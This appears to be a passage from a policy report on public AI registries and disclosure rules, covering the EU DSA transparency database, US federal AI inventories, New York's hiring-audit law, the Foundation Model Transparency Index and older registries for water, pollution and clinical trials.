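Splitting the list also makes it harder to search. GSA, the federal government's purchasing agency, offers its main inventory and its list of commercial tools as two downloads, so someone looking for every use of a product has to search both. A single file with a column marking common commercial uses would let readers hide those entries without removing them from the file.

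### Billions of entries with standard fields

Standard fields have been tested at a far larger scale in content moderation. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes or restricts a user's content must give the user a statement of reasons and send it, without personal data, to a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* reported 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms in 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Each entry describes a decision rather than an AI system, but the database's designers faced the same choice between comparable fields and detailed explanations.

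Each statement has up to 35 fields, including a compulsory choice from 17 categories. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the search page covers the last 180 days and that the public dashboard cannot filter by country or language. Daily files of the individual statements stay online for 18 months. Researchers can also apply to query the last six months from their own programs, but each query returns at most 1,000 rows, according to the Commission's *Research API*.

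Summaries make this volume manageable. Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* puts the full archive at about four terabytes, but the Commission's monthly summaries at about seven megabytes each when compressed. Maynard used the summaries to build a searchable website. Google Shopping had filed most of the statements, mainly about product listings, so a total for all platforms reveals little about social media. NASA's research projects distort the American totals in a similar way.

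The standard fields did let researchers find broad patterns. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of 439 million statements from eight very large platforms, found that platforms make most moderation decisions automatically and apply them uniformly across Europe. The fields also exposed contradictions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own periodic reports. The table shows how often platforms reported enforcing their own terms without an outside complaint, which should match in both sources.

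| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in its own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Platforms must submit statements "without undue delay", but Trujillo and colleagues found a median delay of 31 days for X and 18 for TikTok. X also reported handling almost every case manually on the day the content appeared, which the researchers considered implausible. They could make these checks because the platforms used standard fields and because there was a second source, which most AI registries lack.

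Researchers could not use the database to judge whether a decision was right, because it does not contain the content the decision was about. They often couldn't tell which rule a platform had applied either. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites earlier research which found that platforms cite their own terms instead of a law in over 99.8% of statements. The most common category is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". The type of content was also sometimes unclear. Pinterest entered "other" for all its statements and labelled nearly all of them "Pin", which can mean an image or a video.

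Platforms have an incentive to give vague answers, and Ranucci and colleagues argue that the form's design is also partly responsible. Its catch-all category has subcategories for nudity, age limits and forbidden goods, which overlap with the specific categories for protecting minors and for unsafe products. A platform that removes an advert for a banned knife could truthfully choose either the catch-all or the unsafe products category. The researchers also had a language model sort 447 policy documents into the 17 categories, and it chose the catch-all most often. This is weaker evidence than the overlap in the form itself, because a human reader agreed with only about 30% of the specific categories the model assigned in a test sample. The researchers recommend a compulsory field for the kind of rule, and extra options for each type of service in addition to a shared core.

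Free text did not make up for the vague categories. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an earlier audit by Trujillo and other researchers, used the smaller version of the daily files for 353 million statements because the team considered the four omitted fields uninformative for its questions. Three of those fields hold the platforms' longer explanations. The fourth records where a decision applies, which is essential for studying whether platforms treat European countries alike. One study's needs are therefore a poor guide to which fields a registry can drop.

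Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Big data, small answers* that the form, guidelines and access tools stop the database from meeting its aims even before anyone analyses the data. AI registries can avoid some of these problems because they are much smaller. At 100 words each, descriptions of all 3,611 American uses would come to about 361,000 words, which an ordinary computer can search in full. An AI registry therefore has little technical reason to shorten its descriptions, and the limit on their length is the time officials need to write them.

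Software can also add categories after publication, as an analyst did for China's lists, but someone has to check the results, and software cannot recover facts that nobody recorded. Trujillo and colleagues gave completeness the most weight in their scores for this reason. A specific sentence about what a system does is therefore usually more useful than a choice from a list when officials have time for only one.

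### Short entries for all systems and long ones for some

A layered registry requires a few fields for every system and many more for risky ones. Suppose a government has 1,000 systems, of which 100 are risky, and that a long entry takes four hours and a short one takes half an hour. Writing long entries for all the systems would take 4,000 hours, while writing long entries for the risky ones and short entries for the other 900 would take 850. These numbers are invented, but four hours is in the middle of the range the British government estimates for its own template.

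Layering also limits the damage from errors in self-classification. If officials wrongly decide that 30 of the 100 risky systems are harmless, readers can still find a name, a purpose and a contact address for each. In a registry that lists only risky systems, those 30 would be missing.

The American inventory has this design, yet agencies left gaps in most of the longer entries. Shorter entries for harmless systems free up time, but officials may not spend it on the risky ones. The rule for which systems need a long entry could also be simpler. "Does the software score or rank individual people?" is easier for officials to answer, and for outsiders to check, than "Is its output a principal basis for a decision?" A question about scoring would miss some risky systems, such as those that control equipment, so the form would need a few more questions like it.

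The search page can use the same layers. It could show systems that affect individuals first and let visitors include internal software in the results with one click. The registry could then be complete without making the entries most people want harder to find.

### Reaching people who do not search

The best design depends on who visits a registry and what they look for. Better search alone would not have satisfied the Dutch users who asked for fewer blank fields in 2023. But they were people such as regulators and researchers, so their answers are little evidence of what people affected by an algorithm look for. Counts of online activity are also a weak guide. A saved copy of OMB's page for the 2024 inventory shows that 59 GitHub users had bookmarked it and seven had copied it to their own accounts, but anyone can read or download the files without doing either.

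In Computer Weekly's *Netherlands wants watchdog to reduce bias in artificial intelligence*, Pascal Wiggers, who researches responsible AI at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, said a more basic obstacle is that people have to go to a registry of their own accord. Wiggers would prefer every web page that uses an algorithm to have a logo visitors could click for an explanation. But Wiggers noted that this is difficult because many algorithms run behind the scenes.

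A public body could include a link to a system's registry entry in the letter that tells an affected person about its decision. In the invented registry with 60% coverage, suppose only 10 of 1,000 affected people think of searching. About three of them would find usable information. If every letter about a registered system contained a link, 600 people would receive one. If a fifth of them followed it, 120 would reach the right entry without searching, and about 60 would find the information they need. The link would need a permanent address, which is another reason for stable identifiers. Officials who had to include the link would also notice when a system had no entry.

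## Whether disclosure has changed what AI developers and deployers do

Most people who look up a registry entry want it to lead to a change, such as a corrected decision, a better system or the end of a bad one. It is harder to measure whether registries lead to such changes than to measure their coverage, because organisations can respond to a disclosure duty in several ways.

Suppose a new rule requires the city that uses ClaimRank, the invented benefit-scoring program, to publish how many of its checks find nothing. The city might disclose more but otherwise carry on as before, reporting that 780 of the 1,000 people whose payments it suspended had valid claims. It might change how it treats claimants, by continuing to pay them during the check or by dropping the program. Or it might avoid disclosure by deciding that its officers only glance at the score and that the rule therefore does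 not cover ClaimRank. Counting registry entries cannot distinguish these outcomes, because a program may disappear from the registry whether the city has dropped it or decided that the rule does not cover it.

Researchers could get good evidence of whether disclosure changes AI systems by testing the systems before and after a disclosure requirement takes effect, both in organisations that have to disclose and in similar ones that do not. Without that comparison, they may credit disclosure with improvements that would have happened anyway. Most research on AI disclosure instead counts documents or relies on interviews.

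### Companies named in a public audit

The study closest to this design examines an outside audit, not a registry. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and found that all three programs made most of their mistakes on women with darker skin. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same companies and added two the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos.

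| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions of their systems within seven months of the first audit, and the change was large. The main weakness is that nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so the study shows that they performed worse than the named companies in August 2018 but not that they had improved less. The sample is also only five companies in a field that was advancing quickly, and the named companies knew what kind of test to expect.

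A registry entry might not have had the same effect. Microsoft's program classified about 94% of the portraits in the first audit correctly, so the company could have truthfully entered that figure in an accuracy field even though the program misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the measure themselves, did not need the companies' consent and published the results of direct competitors side by side. A company could not avoid the audit by deciding that its product was out of scope.

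### What documentation does for downloads

Weixin Liang and colleagues tested how documentation affects users. As part of a 2024 analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, they added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse ones or none. Weekly downloads of these models tended to rise afterwards, though the researchers described the association as moderate.

If the effect is real, developers who want users have a commercial reason to document their models, even without a legal duty. But the sample was only 42 models, all already popular, so the result may not hold for obscure ones. Because the researchers wrote the cards, the experiment tested how users respond to documentation, not whether having to write it makes developers more careful. Download counts are also weak evidence of whether users picked suitable models. A card that warns of poor performance on medical text can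 reduce downloads by helping users who need that capability choose another model.

### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a scorecard for developers of large general-purpose models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 indicators, such as the energy it used in training and its policy on keeping users' data, and give one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes all three editions.

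| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents, with a chance for companies to object | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies' own reports for seven, researchers' searches for six | 41 | 95 |

The rise in scores in 2024 is decent evidence that a public score can lead companies to disclose more. The indicators were the same as in 2023, and companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of them. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used in training. However, some of the new points were easy to earn, because companies could also get them by confirming that they had not used human labour to create training data.

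The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers changed three things. They rewrote the indicators to require more specific information, such as the five largest sources of each kind of training data. They scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also scored six companies that had not agreed to submit a report, whereas the 2024 edition covered only companies that had. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, the three lowest scorers, were all among those six. The average could therefore have dropped even if no company had become more secretive.

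Comparing the same companies over time removes one of these problems. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points from 2024 to 2025, which the new indicators could easily explain. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The new indicators may also account for part of these larger losses, but they applied to every company. The firmest evidence of a reversal is information that a company used to publish and no longer does. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers in 2025, had disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but did not for 2025.

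So the gains of 2024 were partly temporary. A company that publishes a figure because researchers asked for it has no obligation to publish another when a new model makes the old one obsolete. Reputation seems to discourage some companies from disclosing very little, without encouraging them to disclose much more. The index covers five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. A very low rank apparently did not concern xAI or Midjourney, which scored 14 points each.

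The index also measures only disclosure. A company earns the point for reporting its carbon emissions whether they rose or fell, so even IBM's score of 95 doesn't show that its models are safer or its data better.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied attempt to change AI use through mandatory publication. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people in the city have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on their websites and tell applicants about the tool. The audit reports impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects each group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio. It relies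 on applicants avoiding employers with bad results, and on employers choosing fairer tools in response.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for these documents in the autumn of 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers checked the students' findings. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

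The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have used them in ways the law does not cover. It applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer's silence is lawful. The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants.

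When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, in order to comply. Avoiding the tools keeps the company outside the law's scope, but it also means that applicants in the city are assessed differently. Whether they are better off depends on the human recruiters, whose selection rates no law requires anyone to publish.

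The audits that employers did post look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors reported that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. The researchers also know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool. Employers have a good reason to hide bad results, because not posting an audit costs them at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while posting one can help an applicant win a discrimination case worth much more.

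Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered a larger collection of audits for *Auditing the Audits* and confirmed that employers had published few. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit posted up to November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city keeps no central list. Employers and auditors also tended to post each new audit at the same web address as the old one, so people could check whether a tool had become fairer only if they had saved the earlier version.

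Even a complete archive would not have answered that question, because many applicants do not state their sex or race. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. It also advances 10 of 50 applicants who did not state their sex. The true ratio would be 0.69 if those 50 were all women and 0.95 if they were all men. Gerchick and colleagues found that such missing data could often put the audited tools below the 0.8 threshold.

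The authorities did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, described in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department relied on complaints to start investigations, but three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached it. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

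In New York, organisations decided whether the duty covered them, published in places of their own choosing and faced an authority that waited for complaints. Most of the visible responses were silence and avoidance, and nobody can say whether discrimination rose or fell. The case is a good test of disclosure under these conditions, which are common in AI policy, but a poor test of what disclosure could do with proper enforcement.

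### American agencies at a deadline

US federal agencies leave a public record when they change a decision about an AI system. OMB gave them until 3 April 2026 to either apply the minimum risk practices to their high-impact uses of AI or stop those uses. Anyone who had kept earlier versions of the agencies' AI inventories could compare them with later ones to see how each agency responded.

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some disclosed more. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, filled in all nine fields on safeguards for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. Some also seem to have changed what they run. Veterans Affairs moved four uses back to an earlier stage or retired them, and the Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or ended every use that fell short. Others instead reclassified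 systems as no longer high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with its records management software, and the Department of Energy did it with two Microsoft Copilot products at one of its laboratories.

The new labels may well be right, since an office assistant doesn't obviously threaten anyone's rights. But removing a label is also the easiest way to avoid the requirements, because it lifts all of them, while a waiver lifts only one. FedScoop found hardly any waivers.

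The Department of Homeland Security, which runs border control and immigration enforcement, did not update its AI inventory until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the new version with the January one. The table lists the most revealing changes.

| Entry | Agency | Change between January and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | Customs and Border Protection | Lost the high-impact label; answers on safeguards deleted |
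| Consular Consolidated Database | Citizenship and Immigration Services | Lost the high-impact label |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis | Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | Moved from deployed to pilot; answers on safeguards deleted |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services | ICE | Moved from pre-deployment to deployed, with a start date of June 2025 |
| Answer Engine | Transportation Security Administration | Gained the high-impact label |
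| AskTSA | Transportation Security Administration | Entry deleted |
| Hurricane Score | ICE | Retired |

The department explained the loss of only one of the two labels, stating that the visa database is a search tool and not a principal basis for any decision. For the travellers' identity tool, it removed both the label and the evidence of its earlier work, so readers cannot tell whether the safeguards are still in place. The licence plate tool had been operational since September 2025, and pilots are exempt from the minimum practices only if they are limited in scale and duration. The inventory would look the same whether ICE scaled the tool back or only changed how it described it.

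The 2026 changes are better evidence of relabelling than the fall in the share of flagged uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, because agencies removed labels in 2026 while the definition stayed the same and a deadline was approaching or had just passed. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of flagged uses rose, but the total number of listed uses rose faster. The Trump administration had also replaced the Biden administration's test, whether AI controls or significantly influences an outcome, with the narrower "principal basis". Even so, 85% of the risky uses that Brookings could match by name kept an equivalent label, and eight other uses gained one, including tools for medical diagnosis and billing.

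How an agency first classifies its systems may matter more than any later change. FedScoop reported that the Department of Health and Human Services labelled just two of its nearly 450 uses high-impact, so only those two could later lose the label.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the agencies' own statements, and nobody inspected the systems. Publicity also probably did not cause the changes. Agencies had to apply safeguards or stop using the systems, so they would have had the same motive to relabel them if the inventory had been secret. Publication mainly allowed outsiders to detect the relabeling.

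### Changes inside the organisations that register

Registration might also change behaviour before anyone outside the organisation reads an entry. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, looked for this effect in the Netherlands by interviewing 27 people and analysing 33 policy documents. Some interviewees worked for public organisations that fill in registers, and others for the regulators and campaign groups meant to use them.

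Nieuwenhuizen's findings partly support critics of registries. Public organisations disclosed information selectively, and the regulators and campaigners did not find the registers useful. But Nieuwenhuizen also found signs of a disciplining effect, in which having to fill in the form pushes an organisation to take stock of its algorithms and use them more responsibly. Amsterdam's officials describe something similar. According to NL Digital Government, the city treats registration as the start of a discussion about safeguards and responsibilities, and the first question in its internal quality procedure is whether it should want the system at all.

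Nieuwenhuizen is right to describe the disciplining effect as potential. Officials who spent days filling in forms have reason to tell an interviewer that the work was worthwhile. The study did not compare algorithms before and after registration, or organisations that register with those that do not. Amsterdam was also describing its own procedures. The evidence would be stronger if it included a list of systems that officials changed or cancelled because they could not complete an entry.

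Registration can make officials examine their algorithms more carefully even if they publish only some of them, but the benefit depends on when they choose which to publish. If they pick the harmless algorithms first and examine only those, registration improves the systems that needed it least. Documenting every algorithm before choosing means that they also examine the ones they don't publish. Slides by Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet (2023) put documentation before review and publication, which is the more promising order. The slides also list "gaming the system" under the review stage, so an organisation may be more candid in its internal records than in its public entry.

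The UK government has come closer than most to measuring an effect on the public, but it has released no findings. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service planned to assess within a year whether its published records achieved their original aims. The government's roadmap for digital services lists an evaluation of the records' impact on public trust as completed in March 2026, but gives no results. The *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026) for the same quarter covers other transparency work but does not mention the evaluation.

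The roadmap says officials analysed published records to find out how well they increase understanding and trust. This method is odd because reading a record can show whether it is clear and complete, but not how it affects readers' trust. The government could show real entries to half of a random sample of people and nothing to the other half, then ask both groups what they know about the tools and whether they trust them. Ideally the test would include some tools that deserve distrust, because a record should not make people trust a bad tool.

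The research behind the British template does not fill this gap, because it took place in 2021, before the repository existed. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* explored which measures would do most for public understanding and trust. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Engaging with the public about algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2021) reports that 36 people took part, for more than five hours each. They helped to design prototypes, so the research shows what they thought they would want. It also found that few of them knew much about government algorithms or had given them much thought, so few people would be likely to look up a record unprompted.

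### From an entry to a withdrawn system

Registry entries lead to press coverage. FedScoop has reported on Homeland Security and the health department largely by reading their inventories closely and asking officials about them. But documented cases of an entry leading to a lawsuit or the withdrawal of a system are much harder to find.

The closest candidate for a change prompted by disclosure is ICE's retirement of its Hurricane Score. The agency had used the tool since February 2019 to score people awaiting immigration decisions outside detention from one to five, with higher scores for those considered more likely to disappear. The public inventory listed the tool as high-impact in January 2026. ICE had retired it by July, but the inventory does not include the reason. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop she guessed that the tool had not helped as ICE intended. The April deadline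 or the wider scrutiny of ICE could also have been the reason. In the same period, ICE retired an AI tool for screening job applicants' CVs, only months after introducing it and while critics were questioning how the agency vetted its many new recruits.

Registries sometimes disclose systems too late to prompt the first questions about them, although they may help with the follow-up. The Dutch public learned of the foreign ministry's visa profiling from the press, not the registry. ICE's translation tool, which officers use in immigration interviews, had been running for about a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed.

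### Discipline, selection or outside pressure

These findings fit three explanations. Disclosure may improve what organisations do, because people behave better when others can watch. The organisations and systems that appear in disclosures may simply be those with the least to hide. Or auditors, buyers and regulators may cause the changes because they can penalise organisations, with disclosure as one of their tools.

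The evidence for selection is strongest where organisations control what they publish. Selection explains why almost all of New York's published ratios were favourable, and Nieuwenhuizen's interviews also support it. But it cannot explain every case, because the 2024 transparency index obtained new information from every company it had also scored in 2023, and the face analysis companies did not volunteer for their audit.

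There is little evidence that publicity alone disciplines AI developers and deployers. The Dutch interviews make it plausible that it does so inside organisations, but nobody has measured its effect on the systems themselves. *Actionable Auditing* did measure systems, but in that case the publicity came with an independent test, a numerical result for each company and a comparison with rivals, and few registries provide any of these.

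Outside pressure explains the timing best. American agencies filled in missing fields and retired tools around a deadline that could have forced them to stop using some tools. Developers published most of their EU training data summaries only around the time enforcement began. Where pressure was weak, as in New York, or depended on goodwill, as with the index, disclosure stayed low or fell. But pressure also leads organisations to avoid the requirements when they decide how their own systems are labelled, and American agencies responded to the same deadline with both compliance and avoidance.

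The role of buyers is less certain. The top three companies in the 2025 index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may demand documentation before signing a contract. But three companies are weak evidence, and Amazon, which Wan and colleagues also class as business-focused, scored no better than the middle group. In New York, the employers are buyers, since most of them lease their hiring tools, and an employer that learns its tool is biased becomes easier to sue. Buyers may therefore press suppliers for information without wanting the public to see it.

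Researchers in Britain could distinguish between these explanations. In July 2025 the Government Digital Service began offering public bodies tailored help with mapping their algorithmic tools and writing records. If it chose at random which bodies to help first, researchers could compare how many tools those bodies and the others changed or dropped over the following year, including tools that never appeared in the repository. They would need access to the bodies' internal lists of tools, and someone would have to check that tools marked as retired had been switched off.

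## What older disclosure registries show

Hardly anyone has compared AI systems in organisations that must disclose them with systems in similar organisations that do not have to. Researchers have made such comparisons for some older disclosure rules. Americans have been able to look up factory pollution since the late 1980s, violations of drinking water rules since the late 1990s and clinical trials since 2000. A water utility is not much like a city that scores benefit claims, so the results apply only partly to AI registries. But managers in both can respond to a reporting duty in the same ways.

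### The theory of targeted transparency

Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, use the term "targeted transparency" for rules that make organisations publish standardised facts in order to reach a specific goal, such as cleaner air. They argue that these rules work only through a demanding "action cycle". Restaurants in Los Angeles County, for example, must display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. The grade improves public health only if diners notice it, understand it and prefer restaurants with an A, and if the owner of a C restaurant then notices the lost customers, connects the loss with the grade and cleans the kitchen.

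*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) adds that a policy can change behaviour without serving its goal. For example, a shopper may respond to a food label by switching to biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat, which does not lower her risk of heart disease. The paper also found that information has to reach people where and when they decide, and that people need a real choice. Labels on hazardous chemicals at work had little impact, partly because workers could not easily change jobs. A benefit claimant has even less choice, since she cannot take her claim to a city with better software. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a book on eighteen disclosure policies, concludes that such policies are frequently ineffective or counterproductive.

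Restaurant grades were the theory's best example of success. In 2003 Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% after Los Angeles introduced them. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader reanalyzed the data and concluded that the finding does not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades were introduced, so admissions were likely to fall anyway. When Ho and colleagues ran the same test on other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

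Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall in Los Angeles is still pronounced compared with central and northern California, though insignificant compared with the rest of the south. The southern counties are the better comparison because they had been through the same outbreak, so this is a major concession. The grades may still have made kitchens cleaner, but the evidence that they kept people out of hospital is now weak.

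### Annual reports on drinking water

The evidence on drinking water is stronger. Since a 1996 amendment to the Safe Drinking Water Act, American utilities have had to give customers an annual report that lists any violations of water standards. Utilities with up to 500 customers have to supply the report only on request, while larger ones must publish it, for instance in a local newspaper. Those with at least 10,000 customers must mail it, and those with at least 100,000 must also post it online.

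These thresholds let researchers compare utilities with different duties. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, followed 46,900 utilities from 1990 to 2001 and matched those that had to publish with similar ones that did not. After 1998, health-related violations fell by an average of 0.023 a year at utilities that had to publish and rose by about 0.016 at the matched utilities, a difference of 0.039. Utilities that had to publish averaged 0.119 violations a year, so the rule seems to have prevented about a third of them. The effect appeared at once and lasted until the end of the data.

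Customers probably did not cause this improvement. Nearly all the utilities are local monopolies, and the effect was much the same in rich and poor counties and in Democratic and Republican ones. Baker and colleagues think it most likely that preparing the report led managers to learn about their own operations and improve them, though they had no data on what managers did. Nieuwenhuizen found signs of a similar disciplining effect among Dutch officials, but the evidence here includes measurements of water quality.

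The study has weaknesses, some of which its authors point out:

- Government auditors estimated that states pass on only about 76% of health-related violations correctly to the federal database. If large and small utilities differed in this, the estimate would be biased.
- Earlier research had caught utilities sampling their water in ways that avoided violations. Checking for this would have required paper records from every utility.
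- When the researchers left out utilities with more than 10,000 customers, the effect disappeared in the version with the more flexible control for size. Larger utilities may therefore account for much of the result.

It is also unclear how much the form of the report matters. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) found 30% to 44% fewer violations at Massachusetts utilities that had to mail their reports. Nationally, mailing had no significant effect in the main analysis and a small effect in another.

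The comparison with AI is weakest in the information available to report. Water utilities already had to test for listed contaminants, which had legal limits, and the new report brought the results to a new audience. A city that registers a fraud-scoring program usually has no legal limit on how many cases the program wrongly flags, and may never have counted them.

### Factory pollution and changes on paper

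The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) is closer to an AI registry, because it requires companies to disclose their chemical releases but doesn't limit them. Certain American facilities must report every year how much of each listed chemical they release into air, water and land or transfer elsewhere as waste. Congress created the inventory in 1986, after the gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India.

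Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals on the list throughout that period fell by nearly half. The political scientist James Hamilton calculated that the publicly traded companies in his sample lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures were published in June 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. According to Fung and colleagues, some manufacturers had promised drastic reductions almost a year before the public saw any figures.

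It is unclear how much of the decline the inventory caused. Facilities across the country began reporting at the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group, and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Some of the decline may not have happened. Companies often estimate their releases, and Fung and colleagues note that some made only "paper" changes to their estimating methods or definitions. Others may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were possibly more toxic. Fung and colleagues still judge that the inventory reduced harmful releases overall.

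Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' emissions reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the readings did not always reflect the large reported drops. They also checked the first digits of the reported numbers against Benford's law, a pattern in many sets of real measurements in which about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Numbers that people have guessed or adjusted may not fit this pattern. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used the same test and, as the title indicates, found that reports on lead had become more accurate. False reporting is therefore not inevitable when companies supply the data.

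The US Environmental Protection Agency checks only some reports. It telephones the facilities where an error is most likely or would matter most, such as those reporting the largest changes since the previous year, or very low air releases of chemicals that evaporate easily. The agency's inspector general still found inaccurate figures on releases from public sewage works, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams.

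An AI regulator could cheaply copy the telephone calls by ringing every agency that drops a high-impact label or marks a deployed tool as a pilot, since these changes are the AI equivalent of a reduction that exists only on paper. Copying the air monitors would be harder, because a monitor can measure lead without the factory's cooperation, but no instrument outside a benefits office can measure how often the office's software is wrong.

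### Clinical trials: declaring the goal in advance

Trial registration addresses a different problem. Researchers who measure many things can choose afterwards which result to emphasise. A drug that does nothing has about a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial on any one measure at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If researchers track ten unrelated measures and report the best, the chance rises to about 22%. Researchers who register a trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, the public US registry that opened in 2000, have to name their primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment.

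Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and all the later ones had.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
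|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The most persuasive detail is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Nearly half might therefore have reported a success if their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

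Kaplan and Irvin do not claim to have shown cause and effect. They ruled out one rival explanation, tougher comparison treatments, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. But ordinary heart care had also improved, leaving less room for a new drug to help, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Eighteen of the 25 later trials on their list had first received funding before 2000, so their teams could not have registered at the outset. Those teams may have registered before seeing any results, which would still limit their choice of outcome, but the dates make this a less clean test of registration than it appears from the percentages.

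Registration also lets readers check one public account against another. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy between the registry and the article in 74% of the late-stage trials it examined from leading journals. These discrepancies would have gone unnoticed without the registry, although they do not show which version is wrong.

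### What happened when nobody imposed the fines

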